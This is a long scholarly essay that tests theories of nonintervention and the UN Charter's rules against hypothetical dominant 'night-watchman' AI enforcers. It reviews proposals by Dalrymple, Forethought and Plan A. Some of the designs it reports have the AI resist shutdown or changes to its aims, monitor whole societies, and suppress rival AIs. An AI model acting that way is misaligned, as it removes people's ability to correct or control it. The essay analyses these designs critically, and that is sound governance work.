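| Outsiders misjudge what people want | Weakens if the enforcer is better informed |
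| Foreign pressure would strengthen opponents of reform | Remains, though they could do less about it |
| People have a claim to work out their own institutions | Remains |
| Decent peoples deserve respect as equals | Remains, as far as Rawls's argument succeeds |
| The intervening power may be wrong about what is just | Remains, and its mistakes could affect the whole world |

Much of John Stuart Mill's case for nonintervention, often read as a defence of self-government, is a prediction about whether liberty supplied by foreigners will last. In *A Few Words on Non-Intervention*, Mill (1859) argued that a free country should seldom help another people against its own rulers, except by voicing support. He thought the only test of much value for whether a people is ready for free institutions is whether enough of them will brave danger to get them. If foreigners supply the liberty, he predicted,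 a military leader or a group of conspirators will soon take it away. He argued that people become attached to what they have fought for, and that the struggle teaches them to put their country's interest above their own.

An AI could stop the conspirators and guard the new constitution for centuries, which would make Mill's prediction of collapse false. But Mill also wrote that a government ought not to exist if it needs foreign support to make its own citizens obey. A liberal government that survived only because the enforcer suppressed its opponents would fit that description. So only the part of his argument about collapse depends on what outsiders can do. The part about learning to be free has a different weakness, which is that it assumes a determined people can win. The theocracy's subjects might risk everything and still lose if their rulers had automated surveillance and policing.

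Mill allowed outsiders to act when other outsiders had already interfered. He thought Britain and France could rightly have prevented Russia from helping Austria crush the Hungarian revolt of 1849, because "intervention to enforce non-intervention is always rightful". An enforcer would break this rule if it kept a republic's tanks out of a theocracy but let an ally lend the theocracy riot police.

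He applied the rule only among "civilized" peoples, such as those of Christian Europe. He wrote that peoples he called barbarians had no rights as nations, except a right to treatment that would prepare them to become nations. The builders of an enforcer could do the same by respecting the independence only of societies that resembled their own.

Michael Walzer's *The Moral Standing of States* (1980) relies more directly on self-determination. Foreigners know little of the loyalties, resentments and compromises behind another country's government, so he thinks they must presume that it fits its community unless the lack of fit is radically apparent. A government can therefore have a claim against invasion even if it is illegitimate at home and its citizens may rebel. The presumption fails when a government massacres, enslaves or expels large numbers of its people. Walzer also allows foreigners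 to help a nation fighting to break away from a larger state, and to counter another power's intervention in a civil war.

His main example is Nicaragua, where the Sandinista rebels lost a campaign against the Somoza government in 1978 and overthrew it in 1979. Between the two campaigns they broadened their coalition, and in return they had to make fairly explicit commitments about the regime they would build. If a foreign army had rescued them in 1978, even without any loss of life, it would have cut this bargaining short and designed the new government with whichever faction it preferred.

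Walzer also invented a case in which intervention would be easy and painless. Algerian revolutionaries promise a secular democracy but create a religious and military dictatorship, which returns women to the authority of men. The Swedish government has a chemical that, if added to Algeria's water supply, would turn all Algerians into Swedish-style social democrats with no sense of loss. Walzer much prefers Swedish politics, but he is certain that Sweden should not use the chemical, because Algerians value their religion and political history, even though they did not choose them from a range of options.

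Most people would agree with Walzer about the chemical, but besides changing a government, it erases the convictions of a whole population, and that alone would be enough to condemn it. An AI could remove the dictators without altering any Algerian's mind. Walzer's verdict is far less obvious in that case, for which Nicaragua is a better guide.

Walzer bases his ban on invasion partly on the expectation that citizens would resist, and says that if nobody defends a state, invading it is a lesser crime than aggression or no crime at all. But people who would have fought a human army may see no point in fighting an AI that can disable their rifles. Their lack of resistance would then be very weak evidence that they accepted the takeover.

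Better information would solve only part of this problem. Walzer points out that the Iranian revolution grew from political currents that nobody had seen, and a capable AI might well have seen them. But no surveillance in September 1978 could have found the coalition that later won in Nicaragua, because its members had not yet negotiated it.

Luban argued in *The Romance of the Nation State*, a reply to Walzer, that the basic rights to security and subsistence can justify breaching a state's sovereignty. Walzer describes Luban's earlier position as holding that a war in defence of these rights is just if it is proportionate, but a war for democracy is not. If intervention took little effort and did little harm, this permission would cover many more cases. An enforcer that followed Luban's view could act against any government that let its people starve, including many that no one would now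 think worth a war.

### One reform, overnight

Suppose a country passes Rawls's tests of decency but admits only men to its cabinet and highest court. A women's council has objected twice, and each time the judges gave it a serious answer. The enforcer could end the men-only rule overnight by preventing officials from applying it, and no one would die.

There is a strong case for forcing a society to open high office to women. A lawyer aged fifty-five who would make a good judge will never become one if reform takes twenty years, and the men who would object to losing their monopoly have a poor claim to keep it. Luban's list of rights gives the enforcer no ground to act, since exclusion from high office threatens neither security nor subsistence. But a cosmopolitan would call the exclusion unjust, and the usual reply, that ending it by force would do more harm than good, is less persuasive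 when the enforcer can intervene with little harm.

Overnight reform would also undercut the women's own efforts. Members of the council have spent years persuading judges and finding allies, but after an imposed reform their opponents would resent the enforcer instead of answering them. The first women on the court would owe their seats to an AI, and anyone who lost a case before them could use that to dismiss the ruling. Some women may support the rule, while others may want to overturn it by reinterpreting their own religious tradition, partly because the same arguments would help them change other laws later.

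How much these losses matter depends on what the women want, and the enforcer could ask them in a secret ballot. Walzer accepts in principle that rebels with the active and visible support of a clear majority may invite a foreign army, but he thinks such rebels would no longer need one. That may be true of an armed uprising, but women who hold no seat in the bodies that make the rule could be unable to remove it even if nine in ten of them wanted it gone.

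If most women asked for help, the enforcer could hardly cite their self-determination as a reason to refuse. If they asked it to wait, or if nobody had consulted them, the reasons for restraint would be much stronger. Even then, the lawyer could fairly complain that other women had voted away her career. Rawls, who rules out even subsidies for liberal reform, would object to the ballot itself, because a foreign power would be organising it without the government's consent.

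### Humility in a powerful mind

An enforcer might also hold back because its own values could be mistaken. In the blog post *Humble Superintelligence*, Eric Schwitzgebel (2026) proposes designing superintelligent AI to be humble, cautious and multilateral. A humble AI takes seriously the chance that those who disagree with it are right. A cautious one avoids disruption, tries small steps and waits to see how people react. A multilateral one seeks others' approval before acting, without manipulating them.

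Schwitzgebel compares this kind of humility to that of a professor who knows far more about Kant than the students but accepts that a student could be right about a passage. A superintelligence with no equals could stay humble by imagining another superintelligence that disagreed with it. He worries that standard theories of rational choice make everyone "a decider for the world". If an outcome needs only one person's action, the one person in a hundred who favours it can impose it on the other ninety-nine, and a dominant AI would always be in that person's position.

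Schwitzgebel also draws on Edmund Burke, who thought that existing institutions had proved themselves over time and that sudden change has consequences nobody foresees. The rule against women judges may be connected to other parts of the society in ways the enforcer has missed. However, rules can also last because they suit the people in power, so a rule's age is poor evidence that it serves those it excludes. Schwitzgebel also urges caution because superintelligences could not reliably predict one another, but a dominant AI with no rivals would have less of that uncertainty.

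His other model is philosophical Daoism. A Daoist superintelligence might regard people as a nature lover regards wild animals, valuing their untamed lives and letting nature take its "sometimes painful course". In the comments, Jared Harris objected that this attitude could lead it to preserve human societies for their beauty, against the wishes of the people in them, or to manage people invisibly. Schwitzgebel was inclined to agree. If an enforcer valued the theocracy the way people value a nature reserve, it would have no reason to listen to the wife who wants a divorce.

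Humility is a much weaker reason for the enforcer to wait when the harm is plain. Suppose the army in the country with the all-male court begins killing a minority. An AI that is unsure whether liberty matters more than piety can stop the killing without settling that question, because nearly every moral outlook condemns the killing and the victims certainly do. Waiting for more certainty could also do irreversible harm, since people may die in the meantime.

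The all-male court is a harder case because the enforcer can be sure that the lawyer is losing her career but unsure what would happen if it intervened. That uncertainty favours small steps, such as protecting the women's council from reprisals before trying to change the rule. A multilateral AI would then seek approval before going further, but the cabinet and the women it excludes would probably give different answers, and the AI cannot determine from humility alone whose approval it needs.

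## Proposals for an AI that only keeps the peace

Several writers on AI have proposed giving an enforcer a job so narrow that it would seldom need anyone's approval to act. Their model is the night-watchman state, which the philosopher Robert Nozick popularised. Such a state only protects people from violence, theft and other violations of their rights, and keeps a monopoly on force so that it can continue to do so.

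A night-watchman AI would do the job of Nozick's state for the whole world. Four designs since 2022 differ on whom the AI should protect, and each gives it duties that Nozick's state does not have.

### Dalrymple's rule

David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher also known as "davidad", proposed a "night watchman Singleton" on Twitter in August 2022. It would ensure a baseline level of security for its citizens, who might include AIs as well as humans, and do nothing else.

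Dalrymple thought it would be very hard to teach the first powerful AIs everything that humans value, so he looked for a smaller set of limits that would still prevent a catastrophe. He compared this to keeping music below 80 decibels, which protects a listener's ears even if they understand nothing about music. He was optimistic that such limits could keep people safe for a few weeks while researchers found something better, but an order meant to last for generations would need much more from them.

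The limits he had in mind concern boundaries, which he hoped to define with a statistical tool called a Markov blanket. This is a set of variables that separates the inside of a system from the outside, so that each affects the other only through the blanket. A person's skin and senses are a rough example. An AI that guarded these boundaries would try to stop murder and pandemics, which come from outside, but would not try to cure cancer, which grows inside.

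One way to write Dalrymple's rule is to give each citizen *i* two scores. The boundary score *bᵢ* is zero if nobody has violated the citizen's boundaries, and becomes more negative as violations get worse. The resource score *rᵢ* is zero if the citizen has a baseline level of access to natural resources, and otherwise falls below zero by the size of the shortfall. The AI then tries to make this number as high as possible:

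*U* = the minimum, over all citizens *i*, of min(*bᵢ*, *rᵢ*)

*U* is therefore the worst score that anyone has on either measure, and it can never rise above zero.

Suppose a society has three members, all with enough resources. Its law forbids people to imprison their relatives, but one family secretly locks up a daughter who wants to marry outside the faith. If her captivity is a violation of size 5, the violations are (0, 0, 5) and *U* is −5. The AI can free her only by searching and monitoring every home, which is a violation of size 4 for each of the three members. The violations are then (4, 4, 4) and *U* is −4. Since −4 is higher than −5, the AI searches every home, although total violations rise from 5 to 12. It would do the same if there were a million homes. An AI that minimised total violations would leave the daughter locked up.

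The rule also ranks (0, 0, 5) and (5, 5, 5) as equally bad. If the AI could not reach the daughter, it would have no reason to save the other two from the same fate. Dalrymple could fix this by having the AI break ties by comparing the second-worst-off person, then the third, and so on. But this would not reduce the policing, because among eight billion people someone is almost always suffering something terrible, and the AI could raise the minimum only by intervening in households everywhere.

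Rawls would leave this society alone if it were otherwise decent. He judges a people by its laws and institutions, and a decent people keeps its standing even when its police miss a crime. Dalrymple's formula has no term for peoples, so the AI would have no reason to leave the case to the local police.

Punishment is a harder case. Suppose that a decent people jails adulterers after a fair trial, under a law that applies to everyone. The short list of human rights in Rawls's main text does not clearly forbid this. But a prison sentence clearly crosses a person's boundary, and the formula makes no exception for lawful punishment, so it would also count against the republic's prisons for murderers. Dalrymple wrote in 2023 that a night watchman should perhaps defend even the boundaries of aggressors. To allow any prisons, he would have to add a test of when punishment is justified, and liberals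 and theocrats disagree about that.

In other respects the rule requires less of a society than liberals would. A government that bars Christians from its highest court has not crossed anyone's physical boundary, and neither has a court that refuses a woman a divorce. In the divorce case, the AI would have a reason to act only when the police came to take her back to her husband's house.

The resource score goes beyond Nozick, whose state does not supply anyone's needs, and is closer to Rawls's right to subsistence. But Rawls's duty of assistance ends once a people can support decent institutions, while Dalrymple's AI would have to provide each individual with the baseline for as long as the AI existed, even in societies that used the resources to sustain a dogma.

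Dalrymple thought that everyone could safely have their own AI if and only if such a singleton existed, because it would stop those AIs from going to war. He acknowledged that if the singleton's own defences failed, there would be no backup.

### A night watchman for states

*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* starts from countries instead of persons. The post assumes that the United States and China are racing to build artificial superintelligence (ASI), that it will arrive within a year or two of the time when humans still make most important decisions, and that researchers have largely learned how to make AIs do what their designers intend. A leading country or coalition would then build an ASI to keep the peace, perhaps as the centrepiece of a treaty between the two countries.

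The AI's main duties would be to stop invasions, genocide and large-scale bioterrorism. It would also stop anyone from building a comparably powerful AI that was not aligned with it, and would resist attempts to shut it down or change its aims except through procedures agreed in advance. National police would still handle one-off murders.

If the AI saw Russia preparing to invade Poland, for example, it would first tell Russia that the invasion would fail because the AI is far more powerful. A rational government would then back down. If Russia went ahead anyway, the AI would destroy Russia's weapons without injuring anyone.

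To get China to sign, the drafters might have to make an exception for an invasion of Taiwan. The post's author would regret this but thinks it may be necessary, and compares it with the compromises in the United States Constitution, including the one over the slave trade. That comparison should worry people in Taiwan, because the enslaved people had no say in that compromise. A treaty with this exception could also fall far short of Rawls's test, because a representative who might turn out to speak for Taiwan would never agree to the exception, and only governments that know they are strong could demand it.

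Even without an exception, the treaty would need a definition of aggression. One commenter asked what the AI would do if China sent police to Taiwan to arrest people, instead of sending an army.

The post then adds duties that have much less to do with war. The AI would block premature claims to space. The author argues that if England had traded Canada for the rest of the galaxy in a 1700 treaty, nobody should honour that treaty today, because the parties could not speak for later generations and did not know what they were giving up. The AI would also prevent extortion in negotiations. The author's example is the United States threatening to draw pictures of Muhammad unless Muslim countries sign a deal. As a commenter objected, most negotiation involves using leverage, so the AI would need a theory of which threats are unfair.

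The most important of these additions for a tolerant order is a duty to prevent lock-in, the fixing of values or institutions so firmly that later generations cannot change them. The post lists authoritarian rule enforced by AI as one kind. Suppose the theocracy replaces its religious police with machines that detect every conversation about reform. It threatens no neighbour and has killed nobody, but the AI would now have a reason to act against it. The reason is a good one, since a society that can never change gives its future members no say in how it is run. But the duty is hardly minimal, because someone has to decide how much surveillance makes a government permanent.

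A ban on war would also change every dispute it left unsettled. Another commenter pointed out that war is currently the last resort when talks fail, so the parties would need to know what replaces it. On Earth, the natural replacement is for everyone to keep what they have. But if the theocracy had seized a province from the republic a year before the AI began work, the AI would stop the republic from taking it back, and the theocracy would have little reason to negotiate. In space, nobody owns anything yet, so there is no existing division to preserve.

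The author suggests several variations in case one all-purpose AI proves unworkable. Separate systems could handle pathogens, unsafe AI and diplomacy. Or one system could decide what to do, a second could check that the decision fell within the rules, and a third could carry it out. If China and the United States could not trust a shared AI, a Chinese AI could oversee the United States and its allies, and an American AI could oversee the rest of the world. But the American AI might then try to stop an invasion of Taiwan while the Chinese AI tried to stop the American AI, which would recreate the standoff between the two governments.

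Dividing the work among several systems does help with another problem, which is that training an AI to keep the peace may also give it other values. A commenter cited research on emergent misalignment, in which training a model to behave badly at one narrow task makes it behave badly in many others. Good behaviour may spread in a similar way. If it does, the AI might not be politically neutral even if its instructions were. A separate system that could veto its actions would catch some of its mistakes, provided the two did not share the same bias.

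### A night watchman on every spacecraft

*A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), by Forethought, a research organisation concerned with the arrival of superintelligence, applies the idea to settlements around other stars. Forethought argues that punishment would come too late over such distances. If an aggressor conquered an inhabited galaxy, its neighbours might not find out for millions of years, and they might then prefer to strengthen their own defences rather than punish the aggressor. Every probe that left the solar system would therefore have to carry a superintelligent watchman to prevent aggression on the spot.

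Under the watchman's universal code, settlers must respect property rights and must not destroy the universe or create astronomical amounts of suffering. The property rule is partly meant to prevent a race in which settlers burn up whole stars to reach new territory first. The rule against destroying the universe covers dangers such as vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy every particle it reached. Forethought cites Damon Binder's estimate of about a 25 percent chance that a sufficiently advanced civilisation could trigger vacuum decay on purpose.

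To enforce the code, the watchman would keep a decisive strategic advantage within its own star system. It would monitor industrial growth, audit how settlers used their computers and require every departing probe to carry a copy of the watchman. Settlers could ask it to enforce contracts with people in other systems. It might also collect taxes for public goods such as scientific research, which Nozick would not have allowed.

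Otherwise, the settlers could govern themselves as they liked. The suffering that concerns Forethought is many orders of magnitude worse than factory farming, so Forethought's watchman would probably tolerate a planet whose rulers enslaved a lower class of a few million people. Rawls would not tolerate this slavery, though he would leave alone prisons that Dalrymple's AI would interfere with.

Forethought wants the expected number of watchman failures, across all civilisations and the whole future, to be far below one. If each of *N* settled star systems has one watchman, and each watchman has a probability *p* of ever failing, the expected number of failures is *Np*. A billion galaxies with a million settled systems each would make *N* equal to 10¹⁵, so *p* would have to be far below one in a thousand trillion. Forethought accepts that nobody can build a system this reliable today, and hopes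 that backups, error correction and formally verified software will eventually make it possible. Formal verification can prove that a program meets its specification, but not that the specification matches what people meant by "suffering".

Forethought discusses three main drawbacks. First, the watchmen might lock in a bad code. A broad code that was hard to change would cut off moral progress, but rogue settlers could find loopholes in a narrow code or rewrite one that was easy to change. Second, if the watchmen were identical copies, a single bug would affect every settlement at once. Engineers could vary the designs, but each new design would add another chance that one was defective. Third, some people would find life under a watchman less valuable because the watchman restricted their freedom or privacy, even if it never interfered with them.

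Forethought suggests limiting how long the watchmen operate. Once the expansion of the universe has carried galaxies out of contact, a disaster in one could not reach the others, so the watchmen could switch themselves off. If most people who ever live do so after that point, this would protect the privacy of most people, but it would remove the protection against mass suffering.

Forethought would probably oppose the proposal without a strong guarantee that the watchmen would enforce only the narrow code. It does not trust any current government with this power, because tools for finding terrorists can also be used to find dissidents.

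### Plan A and its watchmen in space

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes in detail how governments could reach a similar point without starting from a dominant AI. The AI Futures Project forecasts AI development, but it recommends Plan A, the policy at the centre of this scenario, rather than predicting it. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. Without their intervention, the AI Futures Project puts its arrival in 2030. All AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders.

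Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, explains how it works in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips and track down about 98.5 percent of existing ones. They move the chips to secure data centres where each side can audit the other, and raise a shared ceiling on AI capabilities. Other countries join as observers with little say, in return for access to the AIs and a share of the wealth.

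Around 2040, once people are very certain that the AIs are aligned, governments hand them what Alexander calls the sovereignty layer of government, including control of nuclear weapons. Humans still run the policy layer. A president could decide what taxes to propose, but if someone staged a coup and tried to launch the missiles, the AIs would refuse.

For the decade before that, two governments keep the peace by watching each other. This works only because neither has a decisive advantage, which makes this part of Plan A closer to Rawls's world than any of the other designs. A small theocracy would still be far from Rawls's world, because it would live under a ceiling that two foreign governments had negotiated.

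Plan A's supplement on space governance suggested the watchmen that Forethought later described in more detail. The supplement's proposal would also ban slavery and torture, which brings it closer to Rawls's list of human rights than Forethought's code is. The supplement acknowledges that advanced AIs might have to think hard about exactly what these bans cover, partly because it is unclear what counts as a negative experience. People agree fairly well on the central cases of slavery, but with torture the AIs would have to rule on a theocracy's floggings and a republic's long solitary confinement, and each society would probably expect them to condemn only the other.

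If AIs can settle what torture is, they may be able to settle much else in ethics. One reader asked why the delegates in the scenario don't have their AIs work out all of morality before negotiating a treaty for space. One of Plan A's authors replied that using AIs to solve such problems is basically the right approach, though making them good enough at philosophy may be very difficult. An enforcer that believed it had solved morality would have much less reason to tolerate the theocracy's family law, so the case for a short list is strongest while no human or AI has good grounds for that belief.

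A rule that protects property can be just as far from neutral. *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* objects that the scenario's epilogue lets people sell their claims to galaxies for assets on Earth, so today's rich could end up permanently controlling most of space. The post estimates that someone with a thousand galaxies could live about a thousand times as long as someone with one, because usable energy would limit lifespans. It compares the scheme to Russia's privatisation after the Soviet collapse, when ordinary people received shares in state companies and many sold them cheaply. The post proposes banning the sale of such claims or leaving distant regions for later generations to allocate. A watchman AI that only protected property would make any of these choices permanent.

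### The designs beside Rawls's principles

| Design | Whom or what it protects | Rules | What someone must monitor | Treatment of rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rawls's Law of Peoples | Peoples, and individuals through a short list of human rights | Eight principles, including nonintervention and a duty of assistance | No global system; peoples watch one another | No authority above peoples; outlaw states face exclusion, sanctions and, in grave cases, force |
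| Dalrymple's singleton | Each citizen, human or AI | No boundary violations; baseline access to resources | Enough of daily life to find the worst-off person anywhere | Everyone may have an AI, but the singleton stops those AIs from going to war |
| Night-watchman ASI | States, and populations facing genocide or bioterrorism | No invasions or mass killing; also limits on space claims, lock-in and extortion | Military preparations, dangerous biology and AI training | Blocks or audits rival AIs, while raising the ceiling as it improves itself |
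| Forethought's watchmen | Owners of resources, and everyone whom a galactic disaster could reach | Respect property; do not destroy the universe or cause astronomical suffering | Large industrial sites, computing and launches | New superintelligences must be aligned with the watchman or unable to interfere with it |
| AI Futures Project's Plan A | States at first; later also individuals in space | A shared ceiling on AI; later, AI control of nuclear weapons and bans on slavery and torture | Chips, data centres and zones of rapid economic growth | The two main powers raise the ceiling together; space probes carry watchmen |

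### Why the enforcer must limit other societies' AI

Rawls's principles forbid aggressive war but allow a people to be strong. A night-watchman AI must also limit how strong a people can become. It can keep its promise to protect the republic only if it can defeat any attacker, and it would lose that ability if the theocracy built an AI that could match it.

The enforcer could not wait for the theocracy to do something wrong, because a rival superintelligence might copy itself to hidden computers or disable the enforcer's weapons within hours. The enforcer would have to act before the rival existed, so it would need to know who is training powerful AIs and be able to stop them. Even if the theocracy meant no harm, its AI might turn out to have aims of its own, or another group might steal it. The enforcer would therefore have to inspect the computers of societies that have harmed nobody,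 even if it left almost everything else alone.

*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* proposes raising this limit over time. As the watchman improved itself, it could let everyone else build stronger AIs without losing its lead. This works against AIs that might overpower the watchman, since that risk depends only on the gap in strength. It works less well against an AI that can design a pathogen, because that danger depends on what the AI can do and how fast people can get vaccines. The limit could therefore rise safely only as fast as defences improved.

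Inspections might also have to cover more places over time. *Introducing Plan A* points out that AIs that now need a city-sized data centre to train may one day need only a university department's hardware. A few hidden machines would then be enough to break an agreement, and preventing this might require authoritarian-seeming measures or a general economic slowdown. Plan A therefore aims to finish its work within a couple of decades. Its planners estimate that a country that hid the missing 1.5 percent of chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage from them. A permanent enforcer would have no end date, so unless its lead grew faster than the price of computing fell, its inspectors would move from data centres to laboratories and eventually to homes.

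The limit on AI could matter more to the theocracy than the ban on invasion, because once AIs do much of the work of governing, limiting AI limits how a society governs itself. Suppose the theocracy's clerics want an AI trained on scripture and religious law to advise the courts and teach children. A modest model would pass inspection. If they wanted one as capable as any in the world, the enforcer would have to audit its training, and under Forethought's rules the finished AI would have to be either aligned with the enforcer or unable to interfere with it. The clerics might refuse to take religious advice from an AI ultimately aligned with something outside the faith. The republic might object on similar but secular grounds.

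Better inspection could reduce this intrusion. A commenter on the post about the night-watchman ASI proposed AI inspectors that would search widely for self-replicating weapons, report only on those, and then have the rest of their memories wiped, which is impossible with human inspectors. Another commenter replied that people have good reason to distrust anyone who claims to search for only one thing, and that the precedent would tempt later governments to search for more. Wiping memories prevents an honest inspector from leaking secrets, but it doesn't protect against an inspector with secret orders. The theocracy would need to verify the inspector's instructions itself, and doing so could teach it how to evade inspection.

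Some people would rather have no enforcer. One commenter preferred to speed up defensive technology, or at least to have several enforcers with separate territories and free movement between them, so that people could choose which one to live under. If every society could easily block an invasion or an engineered virus, an enforcer would have far fewer reasons to inspect anyone's computers. But Forethought's argument about space also applies to some threats on Earth. A society that can defend itself against invasion may still be unable to stop another society from doing terrible things within its own borders, or from releasing something that no defence can block.

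Even without the dominant AI, the theocracy might not be free to build what it liked. In Plan A, the United States and China cap everyone's AI for years before any AI has final authority. If advanced AI is as dangerous as all four designs assume, small countries will face limits on it under almost any arrangement that keeps the peace.

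## The UN Charter's rules as a template

Every proposal for a night-watchman AI forbids aggression, but none defines it in much detail. Governments have been trying to define it for far longer. The Charter of the United Nations (1945) sets out a few rules on force and sovereignty that almost every state has accepted, and Rawls drew his principles from the same body of law. If the designers of such an AI copied these rules, they could claim far more consent for them than for rules they wrote themselves.

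| Article | Rule | What an enforcer would have to settle |
|---|---|---|
| 2(1) | All member states are equal in sovereignty | Which groups count as states |
| 2(4) | Members may not threaten or use force against another state's territorial integrity or political independence | What counts as force, and where disputed borders run |
| 2(7) | The UN may not intervene in matters essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction, except through enforcement measures under Chapter VII | Which matters are domestic |
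| 51 | A state may defend itself, alone or with allies, if an armed attack occurs, until the Security Council has acted | How serious an attack must be, and whether a state may strike first |
| 39–42 (in Chapter VII) | The Security Council decides whether there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression, and may impose sanctions or use force | When to respond, and how strongly |
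| 27 | The Council needs nine of its fifteen votes, and each of the five permanent members can veto any decision that is not procedural | Whether anyone can overrule it |

Suppose the republic's tanks cross the theocracy's border again, this time with no dominant AI to stop them. The invasion breaks Article 2(4). Article 51 lets the theocracy and its allies fight back, but they must report their actions to the Security Council. The Council can then find that the republic has committed aggression, impose sanctions and, if sanctions would not be enough, authorise force. It has no army, so it depends on troops that member states agree to supply.

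Article 2(7) would normally protect the theocracy's divorce law from UN intervention, but it makes an exception for enforcement measures, and the Security Council decides for itself what threatens the peace. If the Council found that the law was driving thousands of women across the border and destabilising the region, it could act. A state's control of its domestic affairs therefore depends on the Council's restraint, and an enforcer that took over the Council's powers would have the same discretion.

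The permanent members are China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. A Council member that is party to a dispute must abstain on votes about a peaceful settlement, but not on votes about sanctions or force. Russia could therefore block any measure against its invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The United States could do the same after it and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, 2026. The Council could not declare either war an act of aggression if the attacker vetoed the declaration.

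### Where the texts leave the decision open

The Charter does not define aggression. Wilmshurst, in *Definition of Aggression* (2008), recounts the effort to define it. In 1951 a legal expert asked by the UN to study the question concluded that no definition was possible. Three special committees failed to agree on one, and a fourth succeeded in 1974 after difficult compromises. One of the hardest points was whether a state commits aggression by supporting armed bands that attack its neighbour. The committee settled on a narrower clause about sending them.

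The UN General Assembly's *Definition of Aggression* lists seven kinds of act, including invasion, bombardment, the blockade of ports, and keeping troops in a country after its consent has ended. A computer could check for many of these acts. But although a state that uses force first, in breach of the Charter, is presumed to have committed aggression, the Security Council may decide otherwise in light of "other relevant circumstances", such as how minor the incident was. The Council may also decide that acts not on the list are aggression. According to Wilmshurst, it has rarely if ever used the Definition as a guide. An enforcer that copied the text could therefore clear a state that had committed a listed act, or find aggression in an act that isn't listed.

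The International Court of Justice had to make finer distinctions in *Case Concerning the Military and Paramilitary Activities in and Against Nicaragua* (1986). The United States had mined Nicaraguan harbours and had trained, armed and financed the contras, who were fighting to overthrow the Sandinista government. It argued that it was defending El Salvador, where rebels were receiving weapons from Nicaragua. The Court rejected this argument by twelve votes to three.

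The Court ranked hostile acts by their seriousness. Sending armed bands into another country is an armed attack if its "scale and effects" match those of an attack by regular troops, and only an armed attack gives the victim's allies a right to use force. Arming and training rebels is an unlawful use of force but not an armed attack. Giving rebels money is not a use of force, though it is unlawful intervention if the aim is to coerce their government. The Court did not count the American trade embargo as unlawful intervention. It also held that an ally may use force only if the victim declares itself attacked and asks for help, and that no state may intervene because another has chosen a particular ideology.

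An enforcer could use these grades and might apply them better than the Court did. The judges struggled to decide whether Nicaraguan raids into Honduras and Costa Rica were armed attacks because they had too little information about the raids. An AI with good surveillance would know how many soldiers crossed and what they did. It would still have to choose how large a raid must be to count as an armed attack, because the Court set no figure.

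Massacres inside a country are a different problem, because the Charter's main rules protect states. The United Nations' *About the Responsibility to Protect* describes how the killings in Rwanda and the Balkans, and NATO's disputed intervention in Kosovo, led governments to reconsider. In 2005 they agreed that each state must protect its population from genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity. They also said they were prepared to use force through the Security Council, "on a case-by-case basis", if peaceful means were inadequate and a government was manifestly failing to protect its people.

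This wording commits the Council to very little. The Council can act on one massacre and not on a similar one, and a permanent member can still veto action on both. An automatic enforcer would need a rule for what counts as manifest failure and a list of the abuses that justify intervention.

### The record on conquest

Copying the Charter makes more sense if its rules have changed how states behave. In *Outlawing war, it actually worked*, published in Gulf News, the Yale law professors Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro argue that outlawing war did change state behavior, but they credit an agreement that predates the Charter, the Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928, in which governments renounced war. Before the pact, a state that won a war could legally keep the land it took. Hathaway and Shapiro examined all known cases since 1816 in which a state acquired territory during a military conflict.

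| | 1816–1928 | Since the Second World War |
|---|---|---|
| Conquests | About one every ten months | About one every four years |
| Average area seized per year | 114,088 square miles | 5,772 square miles |
| Average state's chance of suffering a conquest in a given year | 1.33 percent | 0.17 percent |

The area seized each year fell by about 95 percent. Hathaway and Shapiro accept that nuclear weapons and trade might explain much of this drop. Their best evidence for the law's influence is that states had to return nearly all the land they seized between 1929 and 1948. The Allies used 1928 as the cutoff for these returns, not the start of the war in 1939. China regained Manchuria, and Ethiopia regained its independence from Italy. The Soviet Union, which kept substantial gains, was the main exception.

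The historian Nicholas Mulder reads the same data differently in *Trade, Statehood, and Conquest*. He argues that grouping all the years from 1816 to 1928, as Hathaway and Shapiro do, hides that conquest had almost stopped by March 1921. He finds only two cases involving force in the seven years before the pact, together covering about 1,100 square miles. Mulder thinks that trade and foreign investment had made conquest less attractive, and that the powers signed the pact because the existing order already suited them. Conquest returned when the world economy collapsed in the 1930s.

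Mulder's dates make it hard to credit the pact with starting the decline. But seven quiet years after a world war is a short period, and prosperity cannot explain why the Allies chose 1928 as the baseline for reversing conquests. The law probably did more to decide which conquests would last than to prevent invasions. An enforcer that never let conquerors keep their gains would remove much of the reason to attack.

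The ban has worked much less well against small seizures. *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (Altman 2020) argued that attempts to take parts of states remained far more common than scholars believed. The Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026) describes his new book, which covers 175 attempts at conquest from 1918 to 2024. Before 1945, states seeking territory often started a war and then tried to occupy a large area. Since then, they have more often seized a small area and tried to avoid war. Altman calls this a fait accompli, and finds that many postwar conflicts began when a government misjudged how its victim would respond.

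The land seized is often worth little. In *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate*, Altman and Lee (2022) argue that neither its material value nor its ethnic makeup explains most of these seizures. They trace many to career incentives within armed forces, whose members may take territory mainly to be seen taking it.

Counts of conquest also leave out wars that overthrow governments without moving borders. *The Return of Conquest?* (2022) attributes the postwar decline in conquest to a norm against taking territory, but notes that the United States toppled the governments of Afghanistan and Iraq without changing their borders. The 2026 war on Iran would be counted only if an attacker annexed Iranian land. A ban on conquest alone would therefore permit much of what Article 2(4) forbids.

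Russia's invasion of Ukraine is exceptional among recent wars because Russia tried to take a whole country. RealClearWorld's *Conquest Is Back* (2025) warns that if Russia keeps part of Ukraine, and especially if other states recognise the transfer, more governments may be tempted to try conquest. On this evidence, an enforcer would help most when the attacker is a great power or when the territory is too small for other states to fight over, two cases that the present system handles badly.

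### Five cases for an automatic enforcer

Suppose the enforcer has the Charter, the 1974 Definition and the Nicaragua judgment, and cannot refer any decision to a council.

Suppose a northern province of the theocracy votes to secede, and the theocracy sends in its army. This is an invasion if the province has become a state, but a domestic matter if it is still part of the theocracy. The enforcer must decide which it is, and the Charter provides no test. It lists the self-determination of peoples among the UN's purposes without specifying which groups are peoples or when one of them may leave a state. The Definition preserves the right of peoples under colonial, racist or other "alien domination" to struggle for freedom and receive support, but the province's leaders will say that this describes them, and the theocracy will deny it.

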